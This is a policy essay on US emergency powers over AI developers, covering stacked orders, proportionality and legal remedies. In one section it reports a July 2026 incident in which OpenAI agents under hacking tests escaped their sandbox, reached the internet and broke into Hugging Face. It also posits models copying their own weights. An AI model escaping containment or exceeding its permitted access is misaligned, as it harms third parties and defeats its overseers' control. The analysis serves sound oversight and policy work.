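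In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the Department of Energy had exceeded its authority by ordering a Michigan coal plant to stay open. The three judges unanimously called the emergency power "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop" (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026) and warned that the department's definition of an emergency "invites frequent federal interventions" (Howland, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, 2026).

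The ruling came almost 16 months after the first order, and by then the department had issued five more. In November it issued a seventh. Daly (2026), in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, reports that the department has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seven 90-day orders add up to about 21 months.

The department told PBS News that the orders prevented blackouts, and that Campbell supplied over 650 megawatts every day from 21 January to 1 February 2026, during severe winter storms. That output does not show that the grid would have failed without the plant, and environmental groups argue there is no evidence it was ever needed. Michigan's attorney general called the first order a political stunt. The Trump administration also openly wants to help the coal industry, so some officials may have wanted both to prevent blackouts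 and to support coal.

The costs of the DOE orders fall on others. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that the owner has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open. That is about $560,000 a day over the 534 days since its planned closure, close to the environmental groups' figure of more than $600,000. Opponents expect households and businesses in the Midwest to pay.

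Halt orders against an AI developer could last almost as long. Under the FRONTIER Act, one provisional order and six consecutive final orders could last 585 days. Each order would need a new finding, but that would not necessarily prevent this, because the Energy Department has declared an emergency each time it renewed the Campbell order. An expiry date restrains an official only if someone else decides whether to renew the order, or if the law caps the total duration.

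### Stretching one word

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency. It does not mention tariffs, and for nearly 50 years no president used it to impose them. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug smuggling and the trade deficit, and used the act to tax imports from most of the world. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorize the president to impose tariffs.

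By then importers had paid more than $100 billion, and foreign governments had made trade deals to reduce their rates. Because officials had read a general verb broadly, a power meant mainly for blocking dealings with foreign adversaries had produced revenue and concessions for about a year. On the day the court stopped that use of the act, the president announced a temporary global tariff under a different statute.

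Officials may have similarly stretched the word "export" to reach Fable 5. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law a strained fit. The department could in principle have classified the models themselves as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court is sceptical when agencies claim vast authority from ambiguous statutes, which would also make an unusual use of the Defense Production Act harder to defend. That scepticism protects companies only if they sue, and Anthropic did not sue over the export-control letter.

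### Stacking

Stacking means using several narrow orders that together amount to control. The Campbell orders are an example of stacking over time. Officials can also use different powers against one company at the same time.

Suppose a government wants an AI developer to change its model's political answers. The Commerce Department halts the company's next training run. Another agency seals a copy of the current model as evidence. Observers arrive to check compliance, and a new licence rule cuts off foreign customers. The Pentagon tells its contractors to avoid the company. The company now needs permission to train, sell abroad and work with military suppliers, although nobody has ordered it to change its model. Officials can offer to lift the restrictions one at a time as the company cooperates.

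Courts usually review such measures separately. If each of these five has a 0.9 chance of being upheld and the cases are independent, the company has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of overturning at least one, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of overturning all five. A company that wins one case may remain almost as constrained as before. Real cases would not be independent, since evidence of bad faith in one could help the company in the others if the judges in those cases hear about it.

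The effects of stacking orders can also outlast the orders, because the concessions a company makes to end each one remain in place. Anthropic's commitments of computing power and early access, for example, did not end when the government lifted the controls on Fable 5.

### The 2026 "voluntary" review framework

Officials can stack requests as well as orders. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on AI and cybersecurity. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose those partners together. The National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models qualified. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

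There are good reasons for such a scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that early access may help agencies discover before a model's release how it could be misused. Ball and Frazier had argued in *Kicking the Tires* (May 2026) that developers would have their own reasons to accept voluntary testing. They would avoid blame if their model later helped someone carry out a cyberattack, and they might head off a compulsory scheme.

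Within four months, the framework had become part of a longer series of steps:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | The president orders a voluntary review framework | Not binding on developers |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding order |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners | Government request |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release | No known legal requirement for clearance |
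| August | Officials finalize the framework without publishing it | Described as voluntary |
| 30 September | IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that six companies have signed a joint safety commitment | "Morally binding" |

Only the June restriction on Anthropic was a legal order that a company could easily have challenged in court. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." The Center is progressive and often criticizes the president, but *What Should Be Done*, from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion in June 2026. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch, although no one has shown that officials threatened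 the company.

The government disputes this reading. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve companies' releases. CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two people familiar with the matter. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the framework remains secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that officials had not released it, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found the same on 13 October.

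If officials in practice choose who may use a new model, and the company can't safely refuse, they have operational control under the test. Nothing in the public text would prevent them from making that choice for political reasons. The Center for American Progress imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, expects later administrations to use any review choke point as a political tool, whatever its designers intended.

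Developers may also welcome informal control. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the leading companies could use a closed circle of trusted partners to protect their position, while smaller competitors struggle to get in. This weakens a safeguard that the argument for narrow powers relies on, because a company that benefits from such control has little reason to expose it. The 30 September commitment followed a roundtable with the president, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic among the signatories.

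### Clauses that would resist this

A legislature could add the following rules to a narrow emergency law. The periods are suggestions.

1. **No financial interest.** While an order is in force, and for three years afterwards, no public body may obtain shares, options, revenue, votes or vetoes in the company. Any agreement that gives it one is void.
2. **No commands.** An order may make the company stop, preserve or disclose something. It may not make the company build, change, supply or release anything, or keep anything running. If the company must remove a danger, it chooses how.
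3. **One clock.** Time under all halt orders against a company counts together, whichever agency issued them. After 135 days in any two years, only a vote of Congress can allow more.
4. **One case.** A court that reviews an order must consider every restriction that any agency has placed on the company's training, releases or customers in the past two years, and must lift as many as necessary if together they amount to control. The government must give the court a full list.
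5. **Rulings last.** If a court sets aside an order, the government may not issue a similar one without that court's permission, even while it appeals.
6. **No side doors.** No agency may use another law to stop a frontier model's training or release because of a danger that this law covers. The court judges this by the restriction's effect, not by its stated purpose.
7. **Requests in writing.** An official who asks a company to delay, limit or change a model must do so in writing, and the government must publish the request within 30 days, leaving out only technical details that would help an attacker. If the company refuses and an agency acts against it within a year, the agency must prove that it would have done so anyway.

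The single clock allows one provisional order of 45 days and one final order of 90 days under the FRONTIER Act's limits. It would have ended the Campbell orders after four and a half months unless Congress had voted to continue them. It could also end a halt while the danger was still real if Congress deadlocked. A special rule could guarantee a quick vote but not an extension.

The "one case" clause needs to stay limited to training, releases and customers. Otherwise a developer could list every tax audit and workplace inspection as part of a plot, and judges would have to examine the whole relationship between the company and the state. Even with the limit, the court would have to distinguish a campaign against a company from a series of justified orders, since a company that has behaved badly in several ways might deserve several restrictions. The court could easily get this wrong.

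The rule on requests is the easiest to evade, since an official can still make a request by phone. A company that fears the government, or profits from its favour, might never report the call. Rivals, customers and employees could also be allowed to sue, because they may lose from an arrangement that suits the developer and the officials. Criminal penalties for hiding a request might make some officials more careful, but prosecutors who answer to the president may be slow to bring charges.

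The ban on a financial interest would rule out a deal like Intel's with any developer that had recently been under an order. It might also prevent a government from rescuing a developer near collapse. Congress could authorize a rescue in a separate law, as it did for the banks in 2008, and would then have to debate in public the price and how the government would exit.

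## Proportionality and the closed list of remedies

Rules like these forbid certain actions in advance. European courts rely more on proportionality, which lets officials choose among many remedies but requires them to show that their choice doesn't go too far. If judges could apply this test reliably, a legislature might not need to limit an AI emergency law to three remedies.

### The four questions in Bank Mellat

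In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered the whole financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 allowed such an order only if it was proportionate to the risk. According to UK Human Rights Blog (2013), which is run by barristers, the trial judge found that the bank had unknowingly served two companies involved in the programme, despite careful checks.

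In the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the judges set the order aside. Lord Reed's judgment contains the four questions that British courts now ask, which UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) explains:

1. **Aim.** Is the government's objective important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. **Connection.** Does the measure have a rational connection to that objective?
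3. **Necessity.** Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective?
4. **Balance.** Does the harm to the people affected outweigh the measure's likely benefit?

An order must pass all four tests. Connection is easy to show, because the measure only needs a logical link to its aim. Necessity is harder to show, but Lord Reed warned judges not to apply it too strictly. He cited the American judge Harry Blackmun's remark that a judge "would be unimaginative indeed" if he could never think of something a little less drastic.

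The test leaves judges a lot of room to disagree. All nine judges in Bank Mellat's case accepted the four questions but split five to four on the answers, with Lord Reed in the minority. The majority thought that any comparable bank posed the same risk, so singling out Bank Mellat was arbitrary. The minority thought that the Treasury deserved a wide margin of judgement and had good reasons for leaving other Iranian banks alone.

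Bank Mellat did not win until three years and eight months after the order. It then sued for damages, and the Treasury settled in 2019.

### Property under the European Convention

Bank Mellat relied partly on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the property of companies as well as people. The Convention binds Britain and most other European countries, but not the United States. The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces it, distinguishes between depriving owners of their property and controlling how they use it. A state must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value when it deprives an owner of it, but often pays nothing when it only controls its use, provided it strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's.

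A takeover of an AI developer would probably count as deprivation and a halt order as control. Sealed custody is harder to classify, because the developer still owns the weights but can't use them.

Compensation for taking property can be very low. When Britain nationalized the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, it valued the shares as if the bank had received no state support, and shareholders got nothing. The European Court rejected their complaint. If an emergency order had already ruined a developer's business, a government might likewise buy it cheaply, unless the law required a valuation that ignored the order's effects.

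In a more recent case that is closer to custody, British officials detained a superyacht in London in 2022 because of its owner's connection with Russia, although the owner was not personally under sanctions. In *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport*, the courts applied the Bank Mellat questions and upheld the detention, and the UK Supreme Court agreed in 2025. The state held the yacht without using it, for a foreign policy aim that detaining one yacht could do very little to advance. A judge who accepts that might well accept sealing an AI model on thin evidence, especially since a model may be more dangerous than a yacht.

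### The American requirement to consider milder measures

US law has no general proportionality test for orders against businesses. The nearest equivalent is a finding that Congress requires in some statutes. One of them is section 3252, one of the two statutes that Hegseth used against Anthropic. Before using it, the Secretary of War must do three things:

- consult procurement officials
- determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available"
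- notify congressional committees, discussing the milder measures considered and why they would not work

This covers necessity and, to some extent, connection, but not balance. If no milder measure would work, the secretary does not have to consider whether the harm to the company outweighs the benefit.

Hegseth made the required statement and sent six identical letters to congressional committees, none of which discussed a milder measure. In August, the Northern District of California held that he had recited the statutory formula without doing the analysis. An obvious milder measure was to stop buying Claude. Rozenshtein (2026) had pointed this out before the first hearing, and Judge Rita Lin agreed in her March order, finding that the government's measures went far beyond what the stated security concern could justify (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

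The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors sold to the Pentagon. Lin answered that the government had not raised this problem in the memo justifying the designation. She also pointed to a rule that bars contractors from giving subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to companies the government has excluded. That rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude, so the government's concern may have been valid, but it raised the concern in court rather than when it made the decision.

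Government lawyers also argued that the missing analysis was harmless, partly because Hegseth was committed to his course of action. Lin refused to assume that he would have ignored better information. Still, the argument shows that requiring such a finding may do little to restrain an official who has already decided. A more careful official could have written two pages rejecting each alternative, which would have given the government a much stronger case.

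Section 4713, the other statute Hegseth used, requires the same finding. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment reports that the appeals judges asked at the May hearing whether there were less intrusive ways to end the relationship with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld that designation. Kappler notes that the majority called for "more deference" to the Pentagon on national security assessments.

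### When the state has to pay

The constitutional duty to pay for property the state takes adds a cost to a remedy but does not forbid it. As in *Pewee Coal*, the cost depends largely on whether the government takes possession.

During the Second World War the US Army took over a laundry in Omaha for several years. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner was entitled to compensation for more than the rent on the building and machines, because customers might have gone elsewhere in the meantime. If the government took over an AI developer, the developer could make the same argument about its customers.

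In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more essential work. The mine owners lost their income, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Court held that the government owed them nothing, because it had never taken possession of the mines. This is the closest precedent for a halt order, and it suggests a developer would probably get no compensation.

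A regulation can still be a taking even if the government doesn't take possession of the property. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. The Court later held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a 45-day halt is unlikely to be one.

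It is unclear whether the government would owe compensation for placing a model in sealed custody. Removing every copy looks like taking possession, but the government could cite *United States v. Caltex* (1952). In that case, the Court held that the owners of oil depots in Manila were not entitled to compensation after the US Army destroyed the depots to keep them from advancing Japanese forces. Officials could argue that they were likewise removing something dangerous before an enemy could use it.

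These rules make a halt order a cheap way for an official to punish a company. A takeover might cost the government billions, while a halt order could cost a developer hundreds of millions and the government almost nothing. A legislature could change this by compensating companies for wrongful halts, though such compensation has the limits described earlier.

### One danger and five remedies

Suppose a developer releases a model, and government testers find that a certain type of request gets around its safeguards and makes it write working attack code against a control system that many water companies use. Criminals have discovered the method and use it 1,000 times a day. The developer needs three days to build a patch that will block 99% of these requests. Until then, it could limit the model to customers whose identity it has checked, which would block 95%.

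The table shows how often criminals would get help over 30 days, assuming each restriction starts immediately and the criminals don't find another method.

| Remedy | Times criminals get help | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | None |
| Patch alone | 3,270 | Very small |
| Restricted access for three days, then the patch | 420 | Three days without unchecked customers |
| Halt order on the next model | 30,000 | Next model delayed |
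| Sealed custody of every copy | 0 | No product for 30 days |
| Takeover, with a manager who orders the restriction and the patch | 420 | Loss of control |

Protecting water supplies is clearly an important enough aim, so every remedy passes this part of the proportionality test. But an official can make the harsher remedies easier to defend by stating the aim more broadly, for example as "protecting the country from AI cyberattacks". A court should hold the official to the specific danger named in the order.

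The patch, the restriction, sealing every copy and the takeover pass the connection test because each could reduce the attacks. The halt order fails because stopping the next model's training would not affect the model criminals are using. It might pass if the aim were broader, since the next model could be better at hacking. Sealing only a duplicate copy would also fail, unless the aim were to preserve evidence.

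The takeover fails the necessity test because the developer's own staff can make the same restriction and patch without it. A court would probably accept the restriction as necessary, because the patch alone leaves criminals with almost eight times as much help as the two together. Sealed custody is the hard case because it would prevent the remaining 420 uses, and a judge has to decide whether allowing those would unacceptably compromise the aim.

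**Balance.** Suppose one use in 1,000 leads to a successful attack on a water supply. The restriction and patch would leave an expected 0.42 attacks, compared with 30 if the government did nothing. Sealing every copy would prevent the remaining 0.42, but every customer, including any hospitals that rely on the product, would lose it for a month. If a typical attack would cut off a town's water for a day, sealing every copy is probably disproportionate. If it could poison a city, a judge might uphold the sealing.

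The restriction followed by the patch therefore does best in this case, but that result depends on estimates that officials would mostly supply. If they told the court that one use in ten led to a successful attack, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.42 to 42, and sealing the model would look reasonable.

### Rules and standards

Proportionality is what lawyers call a standard, and a closed list is a rule. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard because a judge decides afterward whether the driver complied, whereas a limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule because the legislature sets it in advance. A closed list rules out a takeover before any emergency happens, whatever justification an official later gives.

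The law professor Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply. A rule is therefore worth writing when the same situation arises often, while a standard suits situations that are rare and varied. This is a good argument against a closed list, since AI emergencies will probably be rare and unlike each other, and legislators may fail to foresee a remedy that one of them needs.

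But this comparison assumes that the person applying the law is trying to get the right answer, and the closed list is for officials who may not be. To apply a standard, a judge has to assess the facts, and in an emergency the official knows much more about them than the judge does. A judge needs very little information to check whether a remedy is on a list.

Proportionality without a closed list has another weakness. Because greater dangers justify harsher remedies, a dishonest official can justify a harsher remedy by inventing a bigger threat. A claim that an AI model may help steal credit card numbers might support a patch, while a claim that it may help kill thousands of people might support a takeover. With a closed list, the official can impose nothing harsher than the harshest remedy on it, however large the invented danger.

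A closed list doesn't prevent an official from using a permitted remedy unreasonably. A halt order is on the list whether it lasts five days or 45, and whether it covers one training run or ten. Proportionality is better at limiting duration and scope, and at identifying cases where one company was treated differently for no good reason, as in Bank Mellat. It can also help expose a pretext. Lin treated the gap between the Pentagon's stated concern and its sweeping measures as evidence of a different motive.

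### Why the list needs mild remedies as well as a limit

A court can compare only the remedies that the law makes available. In the hypothetical water case, the most suitable remedies were a patch and restricted access, but the proposal allows only custody, a halt order and observers. A judge comparing those three would find that only custody, which seals every copy, would stop the attacks. The judge might then approve the harshest remedy on the list because none of the milder ones would work.

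A list that is too short can make emergency orders harsher. The government might ask the company to restrict access voluntarily, but a company that distrusts the government may refuse. A better list would include an order to stop serving specified types of customer until the company removes a named danger. This order would only require the company to stop something, so it would not give officials operational control. It should define the customers by something the company can already check. Otherwise, the order could shut down the whole product, as the June rule about foreign nationals did.

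A long list of remedies creates a problem at its severe end, because an official who wants the harshest remedy can argue that the milder ones would fail. Suppose the law allows five remedies, the harshest being a takeover, and a judge has an 80% chance of accepting each argument that a milder one would fail. If the four decisions are independent, the official wins approval for a takeover 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time.

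The judge's findings on whether each remedy would fail are unlikely to be independent. A patch, a restriction and a halt order all depend on the company to carry them out, so the government could rule out all three by claiming that the company's managers can't be trusted. Officials have already made such a claim, since distrust was what remained of the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. If the judge's decision depends only on that claim, the chance of a takeover rises to 80%. In the earlier worked example, where a takeover was worth 100 to an official and lost them 30 in political support, the net gain would rise from 11 to 50.

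Judges are also reluctant to reject such claims when officials say national security is at stake. Even in Bank Mellat, where the government lost, the majority accepted that ministers are better placed than judges to assess whether a measure will limit the risk of nuclear proliferation. The D.C. Circuit likewise treated weighing the risks of a new technology as part of the secretary's job. Lin was more sceptical and found that even maximum deference could not save the section 3252 designation, but companies can't count on getting a sceptical judge.

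Whether a remedy is on the list is a legal question, so judges have much less reason to defer to officials. But the list limits officials only if no other law gives them the same remedy. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could, in theory, use the Defense Production Act to order a company to give other work priority over a dangerous frontier model. That would amount to a halt order under a statute meant to increase production, though the Institute considers such an aggressive use unlikely.

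### Rasser's ladder

The graduated responses that Rasser proposed in July 2026 combine a list with proportionality. They have four steps:

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| Narrow bypass of the safeguards | Patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Conditions on release, narrower access, more logging |
| High-risk ability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required fixes |
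| Acute national security threat | Emergency order, classified review, escalation to other agencies |

The hypothetical water case fits the third row, and the response listed there is close to the one that did best under the four questions. Rasser would require written findings, time limits and court review, and would put the burden of proof on the government throughout.

The ladder's main weakness is its last row, which does not specify what an emergency order may contain. An official who calls a threat "acute" could argue for almost any remedy. That might be difficult under Rasser's full plan, because an independent agency would check the claim, and its leaders would serve fixed terms, so a president could not easily replace them. But if the agency made a mistake or came under political control, the ladder itself would not prevent a takeover. Adding a closed list of remedies to the last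 row would fix this without affecting the other rows.

The plan also depends on having enough technical staff. Rasser thinks a 72-hour check is feasible because the agency would compare an urgent claim with results from earlier tests of the same model. He would build the agency on the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need $84 million a year. Without that money, the agency might have to rely on the developer's evidence or a competitor's, as officials apparently did in June.

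### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to general-purpose AI models. Three articles give the European Commission increasingly intrusive powers.

- **Article 91** lets it demand documents and information from a developer.
- **Article 92** lets its AI Office test a model if the documents are not enough, or if the model may pose a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can request access through the developer's ordinary interface or by other means, including access to source code.
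- **Article 93** lets it ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Although the Act calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers' duties under this part of the Act began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The enforcement powers are only four months old, so there is little practice to judge them by.

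Article 93 is nearly a closed list of remedies. It doesn't let the Commission seize model weights, appoint managers or take shares. The Commission also can't halt a training run, because the Act generally doesn't apply to research and development before a model goes on the market. EU law requires the Commission to choose the least onerous suitable measure, so a developer could ask the EU courts to cancel a recall if a patch would have been enough.

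Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if the Commission's own tests have raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't attach that condition to withdrawing or recalling a model, so the harshest measure is the easiest to trigger, and the proportionality requirement has to limit its use. The article also sets no end date for a restriction.

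Before asking for a measure, the Commission may hold talks with the developer and make the developer's promises legally binding. This could lead to the kind of bargaining that followed the June order against Anthropic. But the promises have to address a systemic risk, which would make it harder for the Commission to demand something unrelated, such as a share of the developer's computing power.

### What "proportionate" adds to the AI Kill Switch Act

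The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the word once in its emergency power, which lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident. The bill doesn't define the word or mention the four questions.

The word "proportionate" does give a company an argument in court. If an AI system hid one harmless action from a monitoring program, the company could argue that shutting the system down for everyone was out of proportion. A court could also give the word a more definite meaning. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate and necessary" had to consider cost. A judge might similarly decide that an order can't be proportionate if the Secretary ignored its effect on customers.

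But the bill requires the order to be proportionate only to the incident. It doesn't require the Secretary to consider the harm to the company or its users, or to find that milder measures would fail. The Secretary must report the incident and the actions ordered to Congress, but need not discuss alternatives. Section 3252 required at least that discussion, and its absence was one of the main reasons Anthropic won. A company challenging a Kill Switch order couldn't object to a missing finding, because the bill doesn't require one. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" can leave an agency discretion, and a court might read "proportionate" in the same way.

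The word "proportionate" also matters more here than it would in a law with a closed list, because it is the main limit on what the Secretary can order. That limit becomes looser as the alleged incident becomes more serious. If the incident were grave enough, the Secretary could argue that handing over the model weights or accepting a government manager was a proportionate action for the company to take. The company would have good replies, including that Congress would have been explicit if it meant to grant such a large power, but it would be making them while the order was in force.

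Congress could remove most of this risk by replacing "which may include", which leaves the list open, with "limited to". It would also need to add the milder measures that the bill mentions elsewhere, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities, so that the Secretary has options besides cutting off access. If the Secretary then had to make a written finding like the one in section 3252, with reasons for rejecting each milder measure on the list, a court could review those reasons.

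## Whether narrow powers are enough in a real emergency

A closed list of emergency powers can make abuse harder but still be too narrow to protect the public in a real emergency. In the six scenarios below, the government is honest, the developer is American, and the law allows only sealed custody, a halt order on a named training run, and observers.

| Scenario | Custody | Halt order | Observers | What the law lacks |
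|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves are copying the weights | Helps only before they finish | Little use | Little use | An order to disconnect machines |
| A finished model has a dangerous ability | Works, but ends any public service | Stops only a successor | Can check that staff obey | An order restricting access |
| A system acts outside its operators' control | Works once the company finds every copy | Misses models that aren't in training | Might give early warning | An order to stop running a model |
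| Managers refuse or cannot comply | Needs someone to carry it out | Needs someone to carry it out | Can report the refusal | An administrator chosen by a court |
| Only the model can repel an attack | Blocks the defence | No use | No use | A contract made in advance, or a power to compel supply |
| Several developers are racing | Little use | Works only if all of them stop | Can show each company that the others have stopped | One order covering every developer |

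### Thieves copying the weights

Suppose an intruder is copying a developer's one-terabyte model to a server abroad. Over a fast network link this takes about 13 minutes, too little time for an official to check the facts, sign an order and serve it. All three remedies would come too late, but so would nationalizing the company. Once the thief has the whole file, sealing the developer's copies would only harm the developer.

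A limit on the speed of outgoing data would change this, but the company has to install it beforehand. Under the limit in the SL5 draft standard, even a copy compressed to 144 gigabytes would take about 53 days to leave. If officials spent 72 hours checking the alarm, the thief would have about 6% of the file, which is not enough to run the model. Officials could then seal the weights, or they could use a milder order that requires the company to disconnect the machines holding the weights until its staff have removed the intruder. Like a halt order, the milder order gives officials no control over the business, so it belongs on the list.

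Observers could confirm that the intruder has gone, but each one is another person a foreign spy could recruit. If a thief already has a full copy of the model, the state has to find and disable the thief's computers, and owning the developer would not help.

### A dangerous ability in a finished model

The three remedies work best when the dangerous model is still unreleased. Suppose testers find that a new model can guide a novice through making a deadly pathogen. Sealing every copy doesn't disrupt customers, because none of them use it yet. A halt order stops the company from training the same ability into the next model, and observers can check that no team is still using the sealed one. Together these remedies are probably enough.

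The government has a fair chance of finding such an ability before release. Rasser reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre has conducted more than 40 evaluations and has pre-release agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

If the model is already on sale, restricting access would often be better than custody, as in the water example. Sealing a model can also deprive defenders of it. The June order against Anthropic cut off the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software for two weeks or more. If the developer has published the weights, neither a takeover nor any of the three remedies can recall them.

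### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models, working as agents, got out while looking for ways to solve the test problems. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" for itself and the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

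The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have broken into an internal service, makes repairs and resumes testing |
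| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in, and it begins containment |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports the affected family of models shut down and locks their weights |
| 25 July | It stops all training and inference for the main model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | It finds and shuts down one more checkpoint |

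OpenAI in effect applied all three remedies to itself. It moved the weights into restricted storage, stopped training, and let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. This is some evidence that the list contains the right kinds of action. But the company also stopped inference, cut off network access and rebuilt parts of its systems, which none of the three remedies covers.

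An order to halt a training run would not have stopped the main danger, because the agents were taking a test, which is inference rather than training. Taking custody of the weights would have stopped them, since a model can't run without its weights, but OpenAI needed ten days from the July alarm to find the last checkpoint. A government would probably have needed longer. The list of powers should therefore include an order to stop running a named model, both inside the company and for customers. The FRONTIER Act already covers "internal use". A standing duty to keep a complete register of copies would make that order much faster to carry out.

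No order could have come fast enough to stop the break-in itself. The agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access in several parts in under 13 hours, and a 72-hour emergency review would have ended more than two days later.

Observers would have had more time, because 46 days passed between the late-May sighting and the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. What the team saw in May was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage, so a separate reporting line to someone outside the company might have helped. It might also have failed, because the observers would have seen the June alarm alongside staff who thought the test could safely continue, and might have agreed with them.

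The US government did not step in during the incident. Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, reported on 23 July that officials were monitoring it. In September, Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless to continue testing after the company detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

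Most of the detailed account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in making its response look good, though it disclosed several embarrassing facts. The case was also an easy one for narrow powers because the company cooperated, no customer depended on the model, and the agents were trying to get test answers. If a model copied its own weights to rented computers, the state would have to order cloud companies to shut those copies down, and its orders would not reach computers abroad. A government manager in charge of OpenAI would have faced the same limits and needed the same engineers for the repairs.

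### Managers who refuse or cannot comply

If a chief executive ignores a halt order, the government can ask a court to fine the company and jail the executive for contempt. It can also order the cloud company to cut off the developer's access to chips. A narrow law can include these ways of enforcing the three remedies. They work less well against a developer that owns its data centres, though the government could have the electricity cut off as a last resort.

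Managers who cannot comply are a bigger problem, because threatening them achieves nothing. Suppose a developer is going bankrupt, most of its engineers have left, and hospitals rely on its model. Someone may have to find the copies of the model, hold the keys and keep the service running safely until the hospitals can switch.

This requires an administrator, which the proposal excludes because the administrator would have operational control. A legislature could limit the risk by letting only a court appoint the administrator, for a fixed period and solely to carry out an existing order. The trigger should be a missed deadline that anyone can verify, not an official's claim that the managers can't be trusted.

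### An attack that only the model could repel

Suppose a hostile foreign government is breaking into the electricity grid, and only one developer's model can find the flaws quickly enough for engineers to close them. The narrow remedies would not help. Custody would make things worse, because it is meant to stop the state from using the model.

The developer would probably agree to help, and the government can improve the odds by signing contracts before any attack. These would list the permitted defensive uses, the computing power the company will provide and how quickly it must respond. A situation in which only one company can help is also rarer than it sounds. Rasser wrote in July that other American companies were close to matching the abilities of Mythos 5, so if one company refused, the government might get a model nearly as good from another.

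If the company refuses and no substitute exists, the state needs a power to compel supply. The Defense Production Act may already provide one for an ordinary product. A broader power would give officials the use of the model, which is what a dishonest official would most want, and they would nearly always have grounds to invoke it because foreign hackers attack American systems all the time. Whether to include such a power depends on whether an attack of this kind is more likely than a president who would abuse it. Nobody has good estimates of either, but contracts reduce the first risk without increasing the second, which is a reason to leave the power off the list.

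### Several developers racing at once

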